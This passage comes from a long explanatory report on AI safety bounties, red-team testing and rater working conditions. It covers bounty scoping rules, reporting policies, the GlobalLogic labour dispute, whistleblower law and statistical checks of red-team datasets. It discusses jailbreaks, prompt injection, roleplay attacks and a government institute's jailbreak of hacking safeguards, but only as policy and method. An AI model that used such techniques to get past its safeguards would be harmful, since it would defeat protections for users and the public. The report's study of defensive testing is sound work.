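| Rule | Flaws it draws attention to | Flaws it leaves unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed harms qualify | Hijacked agents, data leaks | Bias, hallucinations, poor advice |
| One prompt must answer every question | Universal jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that work on one dangerous topic |
| The attack must start from a clean chat | Failures that one prompt can trigger | Harms that develop over a long conversation |
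| The flaw must appear in half of attempts | Reliable attacks | Rare failures |
| Only the first success counts | Whatever hunters can find quickly | A second route to the same harm |
| Entrants need a record in red teaming | Attacks that experienced testers know | Problems that ordinary users notice |

Some of these flaws may still earn a discretionary award, but a hunter deciding how to spend the next 100 hours can't rely on one.

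Bias is especially hard to cover with a bounty, because a single answer seldom reveals it. Suppose a model recommends 50% of job applicants with one kind of name and 45% of equally qualified applicants with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, a tester would need about 1,600 answers for each kind of name. Software can collect these, but the tester would then be submitting a statistical report rather than steps that reliably reproduce a failure.

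Gradual harms pose a similar problem. A chatbot may slowly reinforce someone's eating disorder without any single reply breaking a rule. OpenAI's safety bounty can pay for unlisted flaws, but only if they lead directly to harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An outsider who notices that a model becomes less careful after 50 messages is unlikely to know how the developer should retrain it.

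Contests can deliberately cover flaws that most bounties ignore. In 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, organised one that tested models in several languages (IMDA, 2026). In one comparison, participants needed 1.09 hours to get past a safeguard in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. An English-speaking professional would probably never have found that weakness, however large the reward.

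### The June 2026 critique and the case for narrow rules

A June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that AI safety bounties are too narrow and unambitious. Its author found that OpenAI had rewarded only six reports in its safety bounty and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI did not publish which reports it had accepted or rejected. Google paid up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products but excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations.

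The author thinks the payments were low most likely because OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but also suggests that too few people may have known about the bounty or that OpenAI may have interpreted its rules strictly to save money. The author dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public version in March 2026, so most outsiders may have had only about three months to take part. The six rewards are also hard to interpret without knowing how many reports people submitted and how many hours they spent on them.

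The post mainly criticizes the rule that an attack must work at least 50% of the time, but it slightly overstates that rule. In OpenAI's announcement, the threshold applies to attacks that hijack an agent or steal data, and the detailed rules quoted in the post also accept less reliable exploits if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. The objection is still sound for hijacking and data theft, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

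The next table shows how many times a reviewer must run an attack for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, and how likely an attacker is to succeed in 30 attempts. It assumes the attempts are independent.

| How often the attack works | Attempts a reviewer needs | Attacker's chance in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 29 | 96% |
| 1% | 299 | 26% |

An attack that works 10% of the time is nearly as useful to a persistent attacker as one that works half the time, yet it falls far below the threshold. Confirming it also takes about six times as many attempts. The extra attempts take little effort if a company can rerun attacks automatically, but much more if a person has to set up each one or judge the result. A company could require hunters to report how many attempts they made and how many worked, then base the reward on the severity and frequency of the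 failure.

Organisers have good reasons to limit what they accept, because someone has to read every report. Wang and colleagues note that even before AI tools became common, most reports to Google led to no confirmed bug, and the vast majority of newcomers never found one. The burden has since grown. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

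In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about its products through the open-source programme that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison. In *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, Garland (2026) links the freeze to poorly researched AI-generated reports, which make real vulnerabilities harder to spot. A bounty that paid for any harmful answer from a chatbot could attract even more submissions, since these take less skill to produce.

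Anthropic also has a reason to rank universal jailbreaks above narrow ones, since a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour while a narrow one helps an attacker with a single task. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools offer, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

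Such a scale can help a company decide what to fix first, but it would be a poor basis for rewards. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find, and that the finder keeps confidential, gets no points for discoverability. That makes it less urgent to fix, but hunters need the largest rewards for this kind of discovery. Anthropic hasn't said that it will use the scale to set payments.

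The post's other suggestions include higher maximum rewards, more publicity within the products themselves, and published examples of accepted and rejected reports with reasons for each decision. The examples would let hunters estimate their chances and let outsiders judge whether the company applies its rules fairly. For private bounties, the author proposes a trial environment where people without a track record could demonstrate their skills. Gray Swan already offers something similar, since top performers on its public platform can earn invitations to its professional testing.

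## What gets reported and what is held back

Someone who notices a flaw still has to decide whether to report it, find a person who will accept the report, and persuade them to act. Testers inside a company may face pressure from their managers. Outside testers may find the company doesn't accept that kind of report.

### Pressure on testers inside organisations

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI or manage its risks. The interviewees included in-house testers, two testers at outsourcing firms, engineers who also did red teaming, and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women.

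Ren and her colleagues found participants through social networks and asked them to suggest others, so some participants probably knew one another. Two in-house testers reported the same team size and the same topic, bias about race and religion, and may have been colleagues. If so, two accounts of a problem could come from one workplace.

Many of the study's most striking findings also come from a single person.

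| What participants described | How many described it |
|---|---|
| Testing began only after the software had been built | 11 |
| Testing took place just before public release | 4 |
| A list of banned keywords set the limits of the search | 2 |
| A boss hinted that the defenders should win | 1 |
| Leaders ordered the testers to stop their attacks | 1 |
| Six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers | 1 |
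| Managers moved the testing of sexual content to women | 1 |

On the fifth day of a test, an outsourced red teamer's boss suggested letting the engineers who defend the system, the "blue team", win because "it would avoid a lot of potential trouble later ...".

Another outsourced tester was ordered to stop while working on weather-prediction software. His team found a way into the system, paused sensors linked to its AI, and produced fake disaster reports. Leaders at first thought the reports might promote the product on social media, but they later became furious and halted the attacks. The attacks had exposed a weakness in the system's architecture that the defenders couldn't fix. Halting an attack can be justified, for example to protect real forecasts, and the interview gives only the tester's side.

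Both accounts fit the most common finding, that testing comes late. Managers have a reason not to want a late report, because it is expensive to act on. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of becoming public and costing the company $2 million, an expected loss of $200,000. If fixing it during design costs $30,000, a manager who thinks only about money will welcome the report. If fixing it after the software is built costs $500,000, including the delay to the launch, the same manager will prefer not to hear about it. These invented figures leave out any harm to users that the company doesn't pay for.

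### Limits on what testers may look for

Testers who work from keyword lists can miss harms that the lists don't cover. One participant, an outside expert on a government chatbot, received four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people each monitored a different set of keywords and discussed only the assigned words. A chatbot could give calorie targets to someone with an eating disorder without using any banned term. Such lists partly reflect Chinese regulation and may be less common elsewhere, but any fixed checklist has the same weakness.

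The expert on the government chatbot also heard a manager tell testers to avoid attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. This saves time if the manager is right, but testers will miss any old attack that still works.

Some companies may want to do no more than the minimum on AI safety. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant, since regulators would go after the worst offender first.

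Rank matters when testers and engineers disagree about a finding. The six junior testers worked on a government project, and another participant described a red team of four part-time interns. An intern who needs a reference from a senior engineer is in a poor position to insist that the engineer's design is unsafe. Ren and colleagues conclude that students, recent graduates and women often do this work, but their sample included only two women, so the evidence about women is weak.

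The engineer at the online retailer said that men on her team who were uncomfortable with AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left. She said managers saw women as more stable and less likely to quit, and gradually gave them all the testing of sexual content. She didn't say whether the team found fewer flaws as a result. But if managers assign a topic to the people they think least likely to leave, those people may also be the least able to refuse it or complain about it.

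Two university researchers, who had no product launch at stake, described a more open arrangement in which red teamers report their findings directly to the regulators of the models they test.

### Where outsiders can report a flaw

People outside a company first need somewhere to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, from developers of large models to makers of chatbots and data tools. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%). Another 40% paid bounties, 16% had a policy but offered no money, and 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel.

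Only 8% of model developers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. Someone who finds a flaw in an app may also not know whether it comes from the app or from the underlying model, which another company may have built.

Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The next table shows how often those policies put certain flaws in scope, meaning the company accepts reports of them under the policy, or out of scope, meaning it doesn't.

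| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction (copying) of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three (27%) put them in scope. Most companies didn't say whether jailbreaks were in scope, but a company may still fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although its policy didn't mention AI flaws.

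Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, treated AI problems as out of scope for their formal programmes but still accepted unpaid reports of them by email or through a separate form. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty to the public.

### The failures that reach the public

Piao and colleagues compared these policies with 320 incidents from 2011 to 2024 that involved companies in the sample. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content (26%) and misinformation (15%) made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. Several large companies wrote at length about model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), though each accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

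The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch. The database relies heavily on news stories and submissions from the public, and a chatbot that insults someone is more newsworthy than a security flaw that engineers quietly fix. A reporting policy may help keep security flaws out of the database if people report them before anyone exploits them.

Differences in how people can report problems affect what a company learns. A security researcher who discovers that one customer can read another's files has a form to fill in, is promised a reply and may be paid. A user who notices that a chatbot gives worse medical answers in Spanish may have only a thumbs-down button.

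### Why companies exclude these flaws

The policies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws:

- **No clear security impact (eight companies).** Amazon described some of these problems as matters of responsible use with no security impact that it could verify.
- **Expected behaviour (seven).** The travel company Skyscanner called some problems "acceptable behavior from LLM models".
- **Not reproducible (five).** Meta excluded results that nobody could consistently repeat.
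- **Low risk (four).** GitHub accepted some risks in exchange for a product that is easier to use.
- **No direct fix (two).** OpenAI has given this reason since its first bounty.

Another reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. This makes sense for conventional security, where the main concern is an attacker who harms other users. It works less well for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the victims may never have used the product.

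The lack of a direct fix is a good reason not to pay for each report separately. If a hundred people each report a different false statement by a chatbot, they haven't found a hundred bugs that a developer can fix one at a time. But the developer could still use the reports to see which topics or languages produce the most mistakes and decide what to work on. An unpaid channel that counts and groups the reports would be enough. Piao and colleagues similarly recommend that companies excluding content problems from their bounties at least track them and share data with outside researchers.

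### Confidentiality, the next contract and fear of dismissal

Many paid testers and raters can't use the public channels freely because they have signed confidentiality agreements. Gillespie and colleagues add that company norms can have the same effect on employees.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. A tester who publishes a working jailbreak for biological weapons could help an attacker, and an unreleased model is a trade secret. But a confidentiality agreement that covers everything a tester learns also hides facts that wouldn't help an attacker, such as how many hours the testing took or whether the developer ignored a warning. It may also stop a tester from telling a second developer that the same attack works on its model. A narrower agreement could keep the method secret until the developer has fixed the flaw, but let the tester tell a regulator at any time.

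Workers who depend on the next contract can feel unable to speak up even when no agreement forbids it. In 2024, members of a unionised YouTube Music team employed by the outsourcing company Cognizant lost that work when Cognizant's contract with Google ended. Google called this a routine end of contract, and Cognizant told Fortune (2024) that the contract had ended on the planned date and that the workers would join its pool of staff available for other projects. These workers weren't AI raters, and a contract can end on schedule for ordinary reasons. But a client that can let a contract lapse doesn't have to explain whether a complaint influenced its decision.

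Vendors, like their workers, have reasons to hold back criticism. A rating vendor that gets up to half its revenue from one developer has little reason to tell that developer that its guidelines produce bad labels. A specialist red-teaming firm may have the opposite incentive, because clients hire it to find serious flaws. That incentive is weaker if the findings would delay the launch of the person who renews the firm's contract.

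Raters usually gain nothing by speaking up, so even a small risk of dismissal can outweigh the reward. Suppose a rater earns the median pay in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, and would need three months to find similar work. Losing the job would cost them about $5,650 in wages. If they think a complaint carries a 5% risk of dismissal, its expected cost is about $280. Many people would still report a flaw that could kill someone, but fewer would report a confusing guideline or a pattern of slightly wrong answers.

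### The GlobalLogic dispute

A labour dispute at GlobalLogic, which supplies Google with raters, shows how such fears can arise. On 21 January 2025, members of the Alphabet Workers Union used the company's internal social channels to send about 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and working conditions. Two weeks later, according to Fraizer, GlobalLogic banned use of those channels during working hours.

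The union, however, alleged that GlobalLogic's new policy banned talk about pay while allowing other topics unrelated to work. It made the allegation in a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces workers' right to act together. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) also reports an allegation that managers deleted posts about working conditions.

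An employer can sometimes legally restrict all social conversation at work, but if it allows chat about films or pets, it generally has to allow chat about working conditions too. In a recording of a staff meeting, a manager encouraged raters to share jokes and memes but said that talk about money and days off was "not really something that is really work-appropriate to share with everyone".

The day after that meeting, Ricardo Levario, who led a team of raters and had circulated the survey, sent a whistleblower complaint to GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job. He told Eidelson that the company said it dismissed him for breaking the policy on social channels.

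GlobalLogic later dismissed two more workers. When his team's workload rose, Michael Bailey had remarked that it would be nice to still have the colleagues the company had laid off. He later shared a recording of a disciplinary meeting in a private union chat, and GlobalLogic fired him after a manager who had got into the chat saw it. The other worker had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union. Rachael Sawyer, a rater who remained after the layoffs of early 2025, described a "culture of fear" in which people learned they had lost their jobs when their logins stopped working.

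GlobalLogic didn't comment. Google, besides placing responsibility on Hitachi, said that it audits whether suppliers follow its code of conduct.

Neither reporter describes anyone losing a job for reporting a fault in Gemini, so the dispute isn't evidence that GlobalLogic suppressed a safety finding. Levario's dismissal also didn't silence everyone, since union membership tripled afterwards. But restrictions on conversation can make flaws harder to notice. Suppose a strange answer appears once in every 1,000 tasks. A rater who completes 200 tasks a week has about a 2% chance of seeing it twice in a week and suspecting a pattern. A team of 50 will see it about ten times a week, but they will recognise the pattern only if they can compare notes or if someone collects their reports.

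### Where the dispute stands

No public ruling has settled whether GlobalLogic broke the law. The union's first charge, the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), alleges retaliation and coercive rules and was still open in December 2025. The union filed a second charge under the same case name in May 2025 over a dismissal, and that case was open in April 2026. In the NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025), which was open in November 2026, an individual in Florida made allegations similar to those in the union's first charge. The docket doesn't show whether that person was a rater.

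Part of the delay may be political. President Trump dismissed a member of the board in January 2025, leaving it with too few members to decide cases. The board has since regained a quorum, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, and may now reconsider several earlier decisions that favoured workers.

If the union wins, the board can order GlobalLogic to change its policy and reinstate workers with back pay, but it can't impose punitive damages or hold managers personally liable.

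The charges don't name Google, but another case could affect its responsibility for contractors. In April 2026 the board ruled that Google and the subcontractor Accenture Flex jointly employ a group of writers and design analysts, and that both must bargain with their union. Google can contest the joint employer finding in court, according to *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), and *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (Smith, 2026) reports that it plans to appeal. If the ruling survives, GlobalLogic's raters could use it to argue that Google shares responsibility for their conditions, but they would have to show that Google has similar control over their work.

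### Whether whistleblower laws protect contractors

Labour law protects workers who discuss their working conditions, but not necessarily those who report a dangerous model. Whistleblower laws come closer to covering such reports, though several exclude contractors.

| Law | Does it cover contractors? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | It covers "covered employees" and doesn't mention contractors | The report must concern a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's own rules |
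| California's general whistleblower law | It covers a vendor's employees but not independent contractors | The report must concern a suspected breach of law |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes | It gives immunity from trade-secret claims but doesn't protect anyone's job |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, including self-employed people and suppliers' staff | The report must concern a breach of certain EU laws |

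SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing a covered employee for a protected report or using a contract to prevent one. It defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a staff member who tests models for biological weapons risks, but probably not a freelance red teamer who does the same work or a rater employed by a vendor.

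The law also defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that slowly worsens eating disorders would probably not meet that definition.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets contractors disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. This can help a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but the company may still decline to offer them more work. The EU directive gives better protection because it counts ending a contract early as a possible form of retaliation. The EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of that Act. None of the four laws covers the many flaws that are harmful but legal.

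### Safe harbour

Outside testers face a different risk, that the company will sue them or close their accounts. Safe harbour is a company's promise not to do either to people who test its systems in good faith. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18% of the others. By these figures, about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, made the promise.

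A safe harbour promise usually covers only testing that follows the company's rules. If jailbreaks are out of scope, someone who tries one may have no protection, even at a company that welcomes research on data leaks. A company could fix this without paying for jailbreaks by extending safe harbour to flaws its bounty excludes. That protection would still need limits, since "good faith" shouldn't protect someone who extracts instructions for a weapon and posts them online.

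Safe harbour does little for raters and contracted testers. They already have permission to test the model, but they risk losing their income if they speak up.

### Shared flaw reports

A flaw in one model may also affect others, but the person who finds it usually has to tell each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The systems' forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, and the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

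Longpre and colleagues then built FLARE-AI, an open-source form meant to replace this repeated work with a single report. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions come next. They need to fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report or send it to any of several dozen developers, security agencies and databases.

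Asking about child sexual abuse material protects the reporter as well as the victims. In many places it is illegal to possess such images, even as evidence of a flaw, so a tester who attaches one to a report could be committing a crime. If a report involves such material, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Few of the older systems give any guidance on this.

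The system also addresses some of paid testers' fears, because it doesn't require a name or store reports centrally. But a report about an unreleased model could reveal who wrote it if only 20 people had access, and testers who report anonymously are still bound by any confidentiality agreement they signed.

FLARE-AI is a public demonstration. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that helped develop it. Several organisations have agreed to receive its reports. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or helps companies fix them faster. A simpler form will also bring in more weak reports, and each recipient still decides whether to act on a report.

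### Direct channels from workers to developers

Raters and contracted testers need a way to reach the developer without going through the vendor. A rater's concern might have to pass through a team leader, the vendor's project manager and the developer's contract manager before it reaches the safety team. If raters report 80% of their concerns, and each of these three people passes on 80% of what they hear, the safety team learns of 41% of the concerns. A direct channel would raise this to 80%, or higher if raters trust it more than they trust their team leader.

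There is little public evidence on how well internal reporting channels work for vendors' staff, so a developer that sets one up should test it. SB 53 requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and to send them monthly updates on what happens next. A developer could open the same system to vendors' workers and state in its contracts that confidentiality agreements don't forbid workers from using it.

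The developer would also have to keep the reporter's identity from the vendor. If the developer records the worker ID number with each report, it can check some months later whether those workers lost access to tasks more often than their colleagues. Full anonymity would make that check impossible, so workers should be able to choose between reporting anonymously and giving their ID number to the developer alone.

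Developers may hesitate to take comments directly from raters because of the volume. If each of GlobalLogic's 1,400 raters sent one comment a week, someone at Google would have to sort about 200 a day. Software could group similar comments, and a person could then read a few from each group. Developers may also have a legal concern. A company that argues it doesn't employ its vendor's workers may not want to deal with them directly, in case a court treats the contact as evidence that it is their employer. A channel limited to faults in the model and the rating guidelines, run by an independent organisation, would reduce that risk.

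## Judging a red-team report or rated dataset by its working conditions

A reader can't observe the work behind a finished red-team report or rated dataset, but can look for eight facts about how it was done. A missing fact limits what the reader can conclude, but doesn't prove that conditions were bad.

| Fact to look for | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| Who did the work, with what expertise and languages | Whether they could recognise the failures in question |
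| Basis of pay: per hour, task or success | Whether they had a reason to hurry, stop early or report borderline cases |
| Hours spent on each kind of harm | Whether "no failures found" reflects a safe model or little testing |
| Task timers, and how often people ran out of time | Whether raters could check facts or had to go by style |
| Exposure to disturbing material, and breaks | Whether late judgements are comparable with early ones |
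| Opt-outs and skipped tasks, by topic | Whether a gap in the findings comes from the model or from absent testers |
| Scope, tools and model version | Whether an attacker with more freedom would succeed |
| Who could reject a finding, and by what definition | Whether the count reflects what testers saw or what reviewers accepted |

The reader can then restate each claim to include the working conditions behind it. "Testers found no way to get help with a biological weapon" might become "in 40 hours, six contractors who were on a success fee and couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation found no way to get help with a biological weapon".

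### What recent documents disclose

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a fair amount of detail about its outside cybersecurity testers. By 5 June, a public bounty run with Gray Swan had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took on the order of 1,000 hours. The attempts produced two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task, and no universal one. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

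Anthropic also explains why these results may overstate how well the safeguards work. Participants couldn't heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The public bounty used similar safeguards on an older model, and the private one was short and open only to people who passed verification.

The UK AI Security Institute got further in less time. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. The bounty required whole tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but 1,000 hours of testing by one group clearly isn't equivalent to 1,000 hours by another. The institute warned against treating its hours as a measure of robustness, because it had a compressed testing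 period and had to adapt its methods.

Anthropic later switched the private bounty to hourly pay because the target was so hard and it wanted to keep people engaged. How testers are paid can affect what they try, so a reader would want separate results from before and after the change.

The same card has far less detail about raters. It includes only the company's short statement about fair pay and wellness standards, so a reader can't assess the conditions under which raters produced the preference labels.

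Academic papers often don't even say what counted as a failure. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own definition. The sample came from research venues, so these shares may not hold for company reports.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two Llama models. A human judged that the attacks had worked on 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them gave opposite results on which model was weaker. One evaluator had flagged many refusals as successful attacks, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or weapons. An automated evaluator, like a manager, can therefore miss a real finding or add a false one,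 so a report should name the evaluator and its threshold. The human labels are also an imperfect standard because they came from one person. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

Preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, and often a timestamp. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that rater IDs are less reliably available, and that records of workload, breaks and earlier exposure are usually missing. James cites a review of 591 language datasets that found inconsistent quality control. For most datasets, a reader will therefore have to ask the owner for the data needed to make the following checks.

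### Anthropic's red-team dataset of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) is an older example of how much a developer can disclose. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models and described the terms on which people wrote them. The 324 testers were crowd workers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so their pay was at or above California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. The Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

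At two sets an hour, the attacks would have taken about 3,900 hours, or less if people worked faster. The researchers put the cost of the crowd workers at $60,000 or more, which is at least $1.50 per attack.

Paying per set also affected the data. Some workers reused the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", changing only X and Y. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive on Mechanical Turk to complete as many tasks as possible. They had no comparison group, but the dataset labels the attacks that came from Upwork, so a reader could check whether the Upwork testers, who were paid hourly, used templates less. The result would be suggestive at best, because there were only 17 of these testers and they were recruited from a different site.

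The researchers took a random sample of 1,000 attacks and had three reviewers from a larger pool judge each one again. Agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was modest, with a kappa of 0.55 among the reviewers and 0.49 when the original tester's rating was included. The number of successes in the dataset therefore depends a good deal on who judged the attacks.

Ganguli and colleagues warned testers about the content, let them choose their own topics and encouraged breaks. Reviewers got hourly pay, a shared chat channel with the researchers, and a preview that let them skip a transcript. In a wellbeing survey, the reviewers rated how upset the work made them at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. But the 49 responses came from only 15 reviewers, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of Mechanical Turk workers who wrote most of the attacks.

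Testers chose their own topics, which may have left gaps. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common subjects, and a reader can't tell whether testers avoided them or didn't think of them. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code. The dataset also lacked successful "roleplay" attacks that the researchers knew about, in which the model plays a malevolent character.

### How findings spread across people and time

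About 50 of the 324 testers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. A simple measure of such concentration is

effective number of contributors = 1 / (sum of each person's squared share).

If all 324 people had contributed equally, the effective number of contributors would be 324. If 50 people contributed 80% in equal shares and the other 274 split the rest equally, it would be about 77. The true figure is lower because the 50 most active people didn't contribute equally.

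When a few testers do most of the work, some conclusions are affected more than others. Ganguli and colleagues assigned testers to models at random, and their comparison of the models held up after they adjusted for each tester's skill. That adjustment can't reveal attacks that none of the busiest testers tried. A reader can check a conclusion by removing the most prolific tester's work, then the next most prolific tester's, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If one tester found most of the serious flaws listed in a report, the report might have been very different had someone else been hired.

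The dates of findings can also help show whether testing went on long enough. If testers find as many new kinds of flaw on the last day as on the first, they probably stopped too early. A decline is harder to interpret, because the testers may have run out of flaws to find or may have been tired. Bringing in a rested tester for the final day would help to tell which.

When the correct answers are known, a reader can compare each rater's accuracy in the first and second halves of their session. Mou and colleagues did this to find the crowd workers whose accuracy dropped while they sorted pictures. Other people stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures weren't the cause. Comparing halves can't distinguish a lasting decline from a temporary lapse, but a running average over 20 items can. One worker, who passed nine of the ten attention checks, dropped to about 15% accuracy for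 some 20 pictures and then recovered.

Without known answers to check ratings against, a reader can look for signs of fatigue, such as long runs of one label, and for changes that many raters make at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether such shifts coincide with new guidelines or a surge of sensitive prompts, after allowing for topic and model version. Fatigue tends to change raters' labels at different times, whereas a new timer can change the whole workforce's labels on the same day. Developers should therefore publish the dates on which they changed timers, pay or instructions.

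### How many independent raters a dataset contains

Raters who share a vendor, a trainer and a timer may make similar judgements, so a thousand of them can supply much less information than a thousand independent people. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect. For groups of equal size n, with one rating per person, it is

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same group. Dividing the number of raters by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

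In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within groups (ρ) is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the data are about as informative as ratings from 48 independent raters. If about half of the raters prefer answer A, the 95% margin of error is ±14 percentage points, compared with the ±3 a reader would calculate by assuming all 1,000 were independent.

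| Correlation within groups | Effective raters, 5 groups of 200 | Effective raters, 50 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 334 | 840 |
| 0.1 | 48 | 345 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 208 |

Hiring more people into the same five groups would barely help, because with a correlation of 0.1 the effective number could never exceed 50. Spreading the same 1,000 people over more groups would help a lot if the groups work under different conditions, but fifty teams at one vendor with the same timer may behave like a single group.

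Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so 0.1 is only an illustration. A developer could estimate it by recording each rater's group and giving all groups some of the same items. Even then, the effective sample size describes only precision, so it doesn't reflect any bias that all the groups share, such as bias from strain or hurry.

### Repeating a random sample under better conditions

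A buyer who suspects that a timer harmed a dataset can have people redo part of it with more time. The buyer also needs a comparison group that redoes it under the original time limit, because raters often contradict themselves even when conditions stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of this inconsistency, so a buyer can't easily avoid it by screening applicants.

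Suppose the original raters had five minutes per item. The buyer draws 400 items at random and has new raters from the same pool relabel 200 with five minutes each and 200 with 15. The new label differs from the old one on 12% of the five-minute items and 20% of the 15-minute items. Ordinary inconsistency explains the 12%. The extra eight percentage points, with a 95% interval of about one to 15, are probably due to the additional time.

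A changed label isn't necessarily a better one, so an expert should judge the items whose old and new labels differ, without knowing which timer each label was made under. The buyer can test the effect of pay the same way, but should keep the timer fixed.

The most useful items to retest in a red-team report are those where testers found nothing. If a report lists 300 scenarios without a failure, the buyer could pick 60 at random and pay new testers by the hour to spend twice as long on each. If none of the 60 fails, the buyer can be 95% confident that under about 5% of the 300, or 15 scenarios, would fail the same longer test. One or two failures would be a reason to retest the rest.

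### Estimating missed flaws from two teams

Two teams that test the same model separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture and recapture, to count animals. If the second team finds half of what the first team found, it has probably found about half of all the flaws. In general,

estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common.

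The formula assumes that each team's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. This assumption fails when some flaws are harder for both teams to find. Suppose a model has 60 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 60% chance of finding, and 60 hard ones, each of which a team has a 10% chance of finding.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
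| True number | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Expected finds for each team | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Expected finds in common | 21.6 | 0.6 | about 22 |
| Found by at least one team | 50.4 | 11.4 | about 62 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 60 | about 80 |

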